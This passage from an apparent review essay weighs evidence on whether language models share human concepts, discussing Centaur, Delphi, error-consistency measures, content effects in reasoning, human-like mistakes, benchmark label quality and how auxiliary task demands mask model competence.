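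One part of the method scores how plausible a system is as a model of human thought:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

Performance match covers accuracy, errors and response times, and generality covers the range of abilities. To measure structure, researchers list mechanisms from a theory of human cognition, such as a limited working memory, and give each a weight. They then check which ones the system implements. If S is the total weight of the implemented mechanisms, the published formula for structure reduces to (S + 0.01) / 1.01, which is almost equal to S. A system that behaved exactly like people in every domain but had none of the listed mechanisms would score about 0.5 overall.

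The score makes explicit what critics think behaviour leaves out, but it can't settle whether they are right, because half of it depends on the researchers' starting theory and psychologists disagree about how human thought works. Someone who doubts that people have the listed mechanisms won't see Centaur's lack of them as a problem.

Da Pelo and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave five current language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101, and had them predict 300 human decisions. They report that the models predicted these decisions about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. They also report that models without such training can closely match human brain activity.

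If this holds up, a model can fit people's choices on the two-step task well without being trained on them. However, 300 decisions are few, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The probability estimates are also a problem, because the researchers asked for each answer 150 times at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Most estimates would then be close to 0 or 1, and since −ln(0) is infinite, the score depends heavily on how one treats the decisions that a model never matched.

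Da Pelo and colleagues also assume part of their conclusion. They describe the five models as lacking the structure of human cognition, so if those models match Centaur's fit, the fit can't be evidence of such structure. But a reader who thinks current language models might share some human concepts could accept the result without concluding anything against Centaur.

### How Centaur's developers have answered

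The *Nature* paper counters the charge that Centaur explains nothing with an example of using it to find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues gave the choices to a language model, which produced a possible explanation: people counted the good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases, people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. They then revised the formula to blend the two strategies. Anyone can read the new formula, and it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5, on a measure where lower is better).

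Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) come closest to replying to the other critics in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of the paper's authors helped build Centaur, and one, Younes Strittmatter, was among the critics who had found that it generated choices badly. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argue that a researcher comparing two theories needs a simulator to be right only about the choices on which the theories disagree.

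They tested this with an automated system in which language models propose theories, design experiments to tell them apart, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. For 25 rounds, Centaur took the place of the human participants. The task was again to choose between two products, but the ratings were numbers instead of "good" or "bad". The researchers then checked the resulting theories against ten experiments with people.

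| Theory | Mean squared error on human choices |
|---|---|
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 |
| Theories found with human participants | 0.018 |
| Follow the most reliable rating that differs | 0.110 |
| Count which product wins on more ratings | 0.161 |

With an error of 0.021, the theory's predicted share of people choosing a product was typically off by about 14 percentage points (the square root of 0.021), compared with 33 and 40 points for the two textbook theories. The theories found with people had an advantage because they came from the same ten experiments.

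This is a real success on human data that Centaur had not seen, but the textbook theories were easy to beat because they don't account for how large the differences between ratings are. The language models that proposed theories also contained a lot of knowledge about psychology, and without a run using another simulator, we can't tell how much Centaur contributed. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited Centaur. It was a variant of one in the training data, it gave no feedback, and each choice was independent of the others, so the problems that Namazova and colleagues had found couldn't arise. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment is far from Centaur's training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) similarly proposes Centaur as a source of simulated data, provided researchers keep checking it against people. Both recommendations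 are more modest than the claim about any experiment expressible in language.

### Delphi

Delphi, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was trained on people's moral judgements, much as Centaur was trained on their answers in experiments. Liwei Jiang and colleagues released it in October 2021, after fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgements. These came mostly from American crowd workers and included the judgements in the commonsense section of ETHICS. Users could type a short description of an action and receive a verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

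Human raters accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers on held-out items. GPT-3 reached 52.3% without examples and 83.9% after the researchers had worked on its prompts. But when the public tried Delphi, they soon found that small changes in wording could reverse a verdict. For instance, adding that genocide would make everybody happy changed the verdict to approval. People who judge actions by their effects on others don't make that mistake, but a model might if it had learned how pleasant and unpleasant phrases affect crowd workers' verdicts. The bear examples and the genocide example both add a purpose or result to an act, and a test set with few cases like the genocide one would not reveal whether a model was judging effects or responding to phrases.

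Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that the project presented a description of what some crowd workers had said as a judgement about what is right. Averaging the workers' answers also hid their disagreements, and a one-line description leaves out most of what matters in a moral situation. The first point matters most for the question of shared concepts, because the 92.1% measures agreement with people much like those who supplied the training data, and a model could reach it by learning what such people tend to say.

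Delphi's developers added warnings to the public version and revised their paper. The final version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, reports the system's biases and limited cultural awareness, and suggests combining such systems with explicit moral principles.

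Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose chatbots can give moral verdicts without a specialised dataset. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, though its training data may have included the published studies that the scenarios came from. Like Delphi, later chatbots have been sensitive to wording. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that several chatbots, which are now out of date too, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip when the same choice was phrased the other way round.

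### Held-out results that response statistics could produce

Suppose Centaur had learned only response statistics, such as how often people repeat a choice, switch after a loss or prefer the first option. It should still predict new participants' choices in old experiments, because they repeat and switch about as often as earlier participants. It should also predict choices in the magic-carpet version, since changing spaceships to carpets doesn't change the pattern of key presses. Maggie's farm is a somewhat better test, but people also repeat rewarding choices when there are three options. A model that had learned only response statistics would therefore be about as likely to score well on these tests as one that had learned the participants' concepts.

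Centaur's advantage over Llama on the logic questions and moral decisions is harder to explain in this way, because the content of the options should matter more. But it could still come from learning how experimental participants behave in general, for example that they are often wrong and rarely consistent. Llama already had some knowledge of logic and morality, and a model that keeps this knowledge but gives the correct answer a lower probability will often fit people better. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that Centaur predicts which wrong answers people choose when it isn't given their earlier answers.

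The product-choice result in the study by Jagadish and colleagues is the clearest example of a result that response statistics would be unlikely to produce. The theories had to use each product's ratings to predict how often people chose it, and habits such as repeating the last key don't help with that. Centaur's choices led to theories that predicted people's choices, so they must have depended on the ratings in a fairly human way, unless the theories succeeded mostly because of the language models that proposed them.

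A more decisive test would change only the instruction. In one memory task in Psych-101, participants press a key when a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier. In the sequence V, X, V, the last letter is a match, but it would not be if the rule were "three letters earlier". Researchers could give Centaur and new participants an unfamiliar version of such a rule, with Centaur generating all its own choices. If Centaur's answers changed as people's did, response statistics could hardly explain the change, because the letters and keys would be the same under both instructions.

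Even a model that passed that test might predict people's answers without sharing their concepts. A teacher who knows that a pupil believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables can predict all the pupil's verdicts on which poems are haiku without making the same mistake. Likewise, a model trained on people's answers might represent what people think about a case without using their concept in its own work. Researchers would therefore also have to test it on tasks that don't ask it to predict what people would say.

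## Whether making human mistakes is better evidence

Centaur reproduces some of people's mistakes because its developers trained it on people's answers. Models without that training also make some mistakes that look human, and these might be better evidence that the models share human concepts than correct answers are. If two pupils both work out that 58 + 67 = 125, each may have added in columns, counted up in tens or used a calculator. If both write 115, they probably both added in columns and forgot to carry the one.

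*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means scoring as well as people, from "human-like" performance, which means making similar errors and being unsure about the same cases. A system can show either kind of performance without the other.

A shared error can be stronger evidence than a shared right answer because it can have a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that solves a puzzle as people do gives the right answer 85% of the time and the most common human wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that uses some other method gives the right answer 75% of the time and that wrong answer only 0.5% of the time, because it usually goes wrong in other ways. The right answer is then about 1.1 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second (0.85 / 0.75),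 while the human wrong answer is 20 times as likely (0.10 / 0.005). The ratio of 20 holds only if nothing else would cause the second model to give the human wrong answer, such as having learned it from people.

### Error consistency

A person and a model can both score 75% on a test without failing the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to check whether they do. It uses Cohen's kappa, the same correction for chance agreement that Beger and colleagues used for their raters:

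c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The two solvers' accuracies are p1 and p2. The solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. The share of items on which they agree is c_obs, and the share on which they would agree if their successes were unrelated is c_exp.

Suppose a person gets 73% of a set of puzzles right and a model gets 77%, which is about what people and o3 scored on ConceptARC. By chance, they would agree on 0.73 × 0.77 + 0.27 × 0.23 = 62.4% of the puzzles. If they actually agree on 70% (an invented figure), κ is (0.70 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624), or about 0.20.

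| Result on a puzzle | Expected by chance | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56.2% | 60% |
| Only the model right | 20.8% | 17% |
| Only the person right | 16.8% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 6.2% | 10% |

A κ of 0 means that the solvers share no more failures than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. If the solvers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.20 is what we would see if one copied the other's result on 20% of the items and did the rest independently (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*).

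People don't all fail on exactly the same items either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, reports κ for each pair in a panel of ten people who identified objects from silhouettes. The average was 0.49, but the pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. If a model and a person had a κ of 0.20, their errors would overlap less than those of two people usually do, but no less than those of some pairs.

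Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition networks and found them even more consistent with one another than people were. But the networks' consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures of one object with the texture of another, so they probably recognised objects differently from people. Later vision models are somewhat more consistent with people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of images.

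The measure becomes useless as models approach perfect scores. κ is 0 if only one solver makes mistakes and undefined if neither does. Leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. κ for such a model and a person who scored 73% could be at most about 0.08, even if the person failed every puzzle the model failed.

Small samples also make κ imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. In the invented example, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When they reanalysed well-known results on vision, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

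A high κ also doesn't prove that two solvers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, since two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list. In effect, κ measures whether the same items are hard for both solvers, and items can be hard for reasons as simple as size. A 30 by 30 grid has more cells to get wrong than a 3 by 3 grid.

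The measure also ignores which wrong answer each solver gives. If a person overlooks a red cell outside the box and a model deletes the box, κ counts the two failures as agreement. Comparing the wrong grids would be much more informative for ARC, and researchers already have people's wrong outputs for most of the public training tasks.

### Logic problems with believable conclusions

The best-known mistake that people and language models share is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it sounds fine. The flaw is obvious if you replace "roses" with "dogs". Psychologists call this a content effect. People reason better when the logically correct answer fits what they already believe. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions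 about 90% of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models for content effects in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024; released in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*). They wrote new problems of three types and gave them to people and to several models of the time, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

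The easiest problems required a simple inference, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models nearly always got these right, whether or not the answer was believable. For arguments like the one about roses, both tended to call the argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Even among problems of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models.

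The third type was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break it, but most people choose D and 3. They often do better if the rule is about something familiar, such as who is old enough to drink alcohol.

Models also did better with realistic rules, an effect that psychology textbooks describe, but they made different errors. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, or two cards of the same kind, such as D and F. Models made these errors less often and more often chose F along with a number. The larger models generally outscored people. The difference in errors is uncertain, though, because in some cases the models' errors looked more human when the researchers scored the answers differently.

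Even when models make the same errors as people, it isn't obvious which shared concept this is evidence for. Someone who accepts the argument about roses is asking whether the conclusion is true, without using the concept of a valid argument. If a model makes the same mistake, this suggests that it substitutes believability for validity, as people do. That is a similarity, but it is not evidence that the model shares the concept of validity.

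Content effects have persisted in models newer than those of 2022. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists studies that found them with other rules of inference, and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers still do better when the logically correct answer is also the intuitive one. But Lampinen and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning sometimes reduced the effect in large models, so the effect may be weaker in models that reason at length by default.

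### Everyday situations

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for mistakes that people and models share in everyday situations. Critics often say that models only match patterns, because their answers change with irrelevant details, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people's answers do too. They wrote 433 short two-choice questions and compared the answers of 142 people and 46 models. One question was "Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is ___ Ali", where the correct answer is still "north of".

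People answered only 71% of the questions correctly, and they did worse on questions about a nearby object, such as a painting, than on questions about a distant city. The table compares people with Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best. The last column shows how much higher the model scored the right answer than the wrong one on its internal scale, so a negative number means it scored the wrong answer higher.

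| Type of question | People correct | Gemma's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass directions, distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| In front or behind, distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action that doesn't change an object's state | 79% | 2.7 |
| An action that changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |

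Across all 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's preference was 0.89. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so people weren't just guessing or distracted. The models' answers still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for how common the words were and how predictable the text was.

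Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If they are right, sensitivity to irrelevant details isn't enough to show that a model lacks human concepts, because by that standard people would lack them too. They don't claim that people or models have no abstract understanding. People can step back and see their mistakes, and the researchers also found components in the models that respond to the abstract relation in a question.

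Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be reasonable, however. In one set of questions, an item is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the item gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people gave the official answer, "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. A reader would naturally and sensibly assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because people usually turn on a stove for a reason, whereas someone with a cup of coffee on the table has probably already made it. A model that makes the same assumption shares some of our expectations about kitchens, which may be better evidence of shared concepts than a shared lapse in logic.

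Gemma matched people less well on questions that differed only in such details, with a correlation of 0.40. It also got only 61% of the main questions right. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did much better than people, getting 90% and 87% right, but their answers were less like people's because they avoided many human mistakes. The measurement may explain part of this lower similarity, since the researchers could record only whether these models' answers were right or wrong, which leaves less variation to compare.

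### Reading between the lines

People also depart from strict logic because they consider why someone is speaking. Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, although she never said so. Now suppose she uses what linguists call a biscuit conditional, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John isn't hungry. Many people conclude that there is pizza anyway.

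*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such questions in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how often people and some of the models drew each conclusion.

| Solver | Paul didn't get the money | There is pizza anyway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
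| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied strict logic to both kinds of sentence. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "if and only if", which suits the lawn sentences but not the pizza sentences. People changed their reading to suit the sentence, whereas most models applied one rule throughout. An average over both kinds of sentence would partly hide this difference, because Llama's near-perfect score on the lawn questions offsets its failures on the pizza questions.

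The answer that we can't tell whether Paul was paid is logically correct. The researchers gave the models no instructions beyond the question, so some may have treated it as a logic exercise. The result shows how these models tend to interpret such sentences, but not whether they could have worked out what Mary meant if asked.

Studdiford and Lupyan found models that were swayed by context as people are, while Morosi and colleagues found models that mostly ignored it. This may be because weaker models tend to give whatever answer seems likely in the situation, whereas stronger ones answer the literal question. Studdiford and Lupyan's most human-like model was small, and many of the most literal models in the other study were leading commercial ones. But Morosi and colleagues found no reliable difference between reasoning models and others, so this explanation is speculative.

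### A comparison across 258 experiments

Researchers can find either human-like or non-human-like mistakes depending on which experiment they choose, so results from many experiments are more informative than any one of these studies. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about topics such as physical events, other people's beliefs, and who deserves blame for an accident. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the researchers compared the models' responses with people's instead of marking them right or wrong.

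For each experiment, R² is the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers. The human participants were also split into two halves to calculate how well one half's answers predicted the other's.

| Type of material | Best model | Half of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better, but progress has been much slower than on mathematics and coding tests, and the best models are still well short of the human figures. Unreliable human data doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments.

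R² can also make a model look more human than it is. If a model blamed everyone 20 points more than people did on a 100-point scale, its R² would still be perfect. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared how the answers were distributed. On text, the best model's distance from people was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human sample. The models' own answers hardly varied from run to run, so the researchers had to ask the models to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. The comparison therefore partly tests what a model knows about people rather than whether it responds as they do.

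Wu and colleagues checked whether models differ from people because they reason better, using the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People got 79% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73%, and Gemini matched people better on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This seems to contradict Studdiford and Lupyan, whose most accurate models were less human-like. Both could be right if a model that is worse than people becomes more like them as it improves, then less like them once it stops making their mistakes. Eleven experiments are too few to test this explanation.

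The match also varied widely within each topic. Gemini's answers matched people's almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within a single paper. So a good match in one experiment on blame doesn't show that a model will match people in another.

### Mistakes learned from text

The web contains millions of bad arguments for believable conclusions, along with textbooks that explain the Wason task and which cards people choose. A model trained to predict this text will learn to make some human mistakes just as it learns to spell, so the invented figure of 0.5% for the chance that a model with a different method makes the same mistake is much too low. If imitation raised it to 8%, the likelihood ratio for the shared mistake would fall from 20 to 0.10 / 0.08, or 1.25.

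Lampinen and colleagues accept that their models may have copied content effects from people, but they also suggest that people and models may have developed the same bias for similar reasons. Believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on them usually works, both for a person dealing with the world and for a model predicting text about it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers suggest changing the training data and checking whether the bias still appears.

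Until somebody does that, researchers can design tests that make imitation less likely:

- New items prevent a model from recalling people's answers to the same question. Lampinen and colleagues and Studdiford and Lupyan all wrote their own. But a model can still apply a general habit that it learned from text, such as trusting believable conclusions.
- Unpublished effects rule out descriptions of the result in the training data. A textbook may explain that people are biased by believable conclusions, but probably nobody had written that readers expect stew to warm up and coffee to cool down. The best version would be an effect that psychologists discover after a model has finished training.
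- Item-by-item comparisons test more than the general effect. A model that had merely read about belief bias would know that people accept believable conclusions, but not which of 20 believable arguments fools them most often. Lampinen and colleagues found a match at this level, as did Studdiford and Lupyan, but it was weaker than the match between whole categories.
- Measures that people don't usually write down are also harder to imitate. Lampinen and colleagues found that models were less confident on problems that people took longer to answer, though not on the Wason task.

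Wu and colleagues checked for imitation more directly by showing models the material from published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title for 29 of 175. The closeness of its guesses to the real titles was not significantly related to how well its answers matched people's. This is mild evidence that recall doesn't explain the match, but a model could reproduce a finding without being able to produce the title.

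Imitation is less of a problem for *same use* than it may seem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people also pick up habits of reasoning from those around them. If a model learns a human habit from text and applies it to new cases as people do, it still uses the concept in the same way. Imitation is a bigger problem for *same organisation*, because a model can learn which mistakes people make without having whatever causes people to make them.

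### Whose answers count as human

All these comparisons need a standard for how humans answer, and many benchmarks have a poor one. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, humour and social situations, and had 117 people answer them. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

| Benchmark | People's agreement with the official answers |
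|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Typical social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 45% |

Guessing would give 50% on the last benchmark. One of its remarks, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", has the official label "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model that scored 100% on these questions would disagree with people on most of them, so its score would be evidence that it doesn't share their concept of support.

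Replacing the official label with the majority's answer would solve only part of the problem. People's ratings of that remark varied widely, and many weren't sure of their answer. If 60 people in 100 treat a box with a gap in its wall as open, a model that always treats it as open gives the majority's answer, but its answers don't show that the case is borderline. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole range of human answers. They add that this may not apply in the same way to tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC, where the answers are much less subjective.

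It also matters which people a model is compared with. *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers treat results from narrow, mostly Western groups as universal, although culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. It concludes that we shouldn't expect models trained on text from all over the world to think like one of these groups.

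Studdiford and Lupyan's participants found it harder to reason about a painting to the north than about a city in that direction. But speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Australia, traditionally use compass directions even for objects within arm's reach, and might not find the painting any harder. A model that shared the participants' difficulty would be like English speakers who seldom use compass directions indoors, rather than people in general.

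People within a culture also differ. Lampinen and colleagues note that people with more mathematical training do better on the Wason task, and other research has linked autistic traits to weaker belief bias. Morosi and colleagues excluded participants who described themselves as neurodivergent, which may have made their human standard more uniform than the population it represents.

The position paper also contrasts people's stable ways of thinking with models' answers, which can change when a question is worded slightly differently. That contrast seems too strong, given how much people's answers changed between coffee and stew. Although models train on text in many languages, they don't draw on all cultures equally. When Morosi and colleagues asked questions in Catalan, several models answered in Spanish or English.

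One reply to the cultural objection is that some concepts vary little between cultures. In the study by Morosi and colleagues, people interpreted the sentences about the lawn and the pizza in much the same way in all four languages. This is only weak support, because all four groups were recruited online and the languages are related. Speakers of Japanese may not share a reading that speakers of Catalan and Italian do. The reply is more plausible for the concepts ARC relies on, such as objects, small numbers and containment, if people acquire these in infancy. Even then, people may agree that a cell in a closed box is inside it but disagree about the box with a gap.

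## When failure does not show that a concept is missing

Failing a test can be as misleading as passing one. A solver that has the concept being tested will still fail if it can't meet an auxiliary demand, which is anything else the task requires, such as reading an image or keeping to an output format. Piaget's babies, for example, may have known that the toy was still under the cloth and failed only because they couldn't organise a search.

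*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses arithmetic to distinguish auxiliary demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but the sum still tests arithmetic. Turning the sum into a story problem adds an auxiliary demand, because the solver also has to understand the story.

### A correct rule and a wrong grid

Suppose a model has worked out that the red cells outside the box disappear. It receives the puzzle as an image of a 20 by 20 grid, and it gets credit only if all 400 cells of its output are right. The probabilities below are invented.

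| What the model has to do | 20 by 20 grid | 6 by 7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | 100% | 100% |
| Get the height and width right | 95% | 95% |
| Read every cell correctly (99.8% per cell) | 45% | 92% |
| Write every cell correctly (99.95% per cell) | 82% | 98% |
| Keep to the output format | 97% | 97% |
| All of these | 34% | 83% |

The model always has the right rule and rarely makes a mistake on any one cell, yet it fails two thirds of the large puzzles. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. If the steps tended to fail on the same puzzles, the score would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 45%, the success rate of the weakest step.

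Suppose another model is equally good at reading and writing grids but uses an unintended rule that is right for half of the puzzles. It passes 17% of the large puzzles and 41% of the small ones. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to have the concept or use the unintended rule should lower their probability that it has the concept from 50% to about 23% after seeing it fail a small puzzle, but only to about 44% after seeing it fail a large one. A pass is equally strong evidence for the concept at both sizes, because the auxiliary demands reduce both models' chances of passing in the same proportion and so leave the likelihood ratio at 2.

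People seldom misread coloured squares on a screen, so they take the same test under different conditions from models. In the ConceptARC study, models given images stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

### Two ways to underestimate a model

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers accept that a person can score badly despite having a competence, or score well without it, but they tend to treat a language model's bad score as proof that the model lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid seeing human qualities in machines, but they think it has led to the opposite bias, which they call anthropocentric and divide into two forms.

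One is *auxiliary oversight*, which means overlooking possible causes of failure other than a lack of competence. Besides auxiliary demands, they list two such causes. One of these is too little computation, as when a student can solve a problem on paper but not in her head. They tested a model that can revise its internal state many times before answering. The test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few revisions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", which is correct.

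A model may also fail because another process inside it interferes. For example, small networks trained on a type of arithmetic sometimes develop a general method while they still have memorised answers, and the memorised answers can cause errors until further training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the general method exists and that researchers can isolate it from whatever interferes with it, in reply to the possible objection that such a network's competence is just fragile.

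The other form is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf would call a model competent at addition if its method worked for all numbers, even if people don't use that method. They would not say the same of a model that had memorised an enormous table of sums, because the table doesn't extend to new cases. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a related warning from vision research in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, but they found that these mechanisms might not be necessary.

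### Giving people and models the same conditions

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that when a machine makes a mistake no person would make, researchers should first ask whether it faced the same constraints as people. As Ying and colleagues summarise his argument, a difference in scores may come from how researchers administer the task to people and to machines.

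Some of his examples involve images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image-recognition network confidently labels as familiar objects. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it couldn't answer "a meaningless pattern". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a similarly restricted choice, people picked the network's label more often than chance. The original difference was therefore partly due to the answers available. Researchers can make a comparison fairer by applying the machine's restrictions to people, or people's restrictions to the machine.

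Andrew Lampinen found a similar mismatch in an earlier study, in which people handled nested sentences better than language models did. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabins holds are rusty", "holds" has to agree with "man" even though "cabins" comes right before it. The people in the study had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these.

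In 2024 Lampinen gave the models a few examples in their prompts, still much less training than the people had received. Large models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

The examples probably clarified the task for models that already had the grammar. A few examples could in principle teach a model something new, as fine-tuning can, but that is unlikely here because the benefit didn't depend much on which words or sentence structures the examples used.

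### Task demands and model size

Developmental psychologists have found that extra demands affect younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank tested whether such demands also affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. They used 13 open models from 2023 and early 2024, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. All are now far behind the leading models, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

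For each of four abilities, they compared a method with high demands and one with low demands.

| Ability | High demands | Low demands | Did the gap shrink significantly with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | ask which word comes next | read off the probability of the right word | yes (p = 0.005) |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | ask which of two sentences is more grammatical | check which sentence the model gives a higher probability | yes (p = 0.046) |
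| Completing digit matrices | write the answer | compare the probabilities of listed answers | yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | write the answer | compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | no |

Models generally did better with low-demand methods, and the advantage was usually larger for smaller models. The main exception was the Pythia family of models, for which the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on word prediction and digit matrices at ten points during its training. Its ability showed up earlier with the low-demand methods.

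The results for written answers are hard to interpret. A model that lacks the ability being tested will be right about half the time when it chooses between two answers but will almost never write the right one, and the gap between these scores will make it seem to have a large hidden ability. Similarly, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but strongly preferred other, stranger answers to both, so choosing correctly between the two was poor evidence that they could solve the problem.

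The grammar comparison avoids this difficulty because guessing gives 50% with either method, so a model without any grammar should show no gap between them. The word-prediction comparison avoids it too, because there are no options to guess between. Together, the two comparisons are reasonable evidence that a small model may "know" something it can't report when asked, though the grammar result only just reached statistical significance.

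Hu and Frank admit that they have only an informal idea of what counts as a demand for a language model. They judged demands to be low when a method was close to what the model was trained to do or when it limited the possible answers. But limiting the answers doesn't always make a task easier. In one study they mention, models did worse at choosing answers than at writing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

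### An argument about grammar

Researchers can also disagree about which test conditions are fair. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models were right little more than half the time and tended to answer "yes". People did better, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

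In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. It was almost always the grammatical one, except in sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another. People had scored only 47.1% on those sentences.

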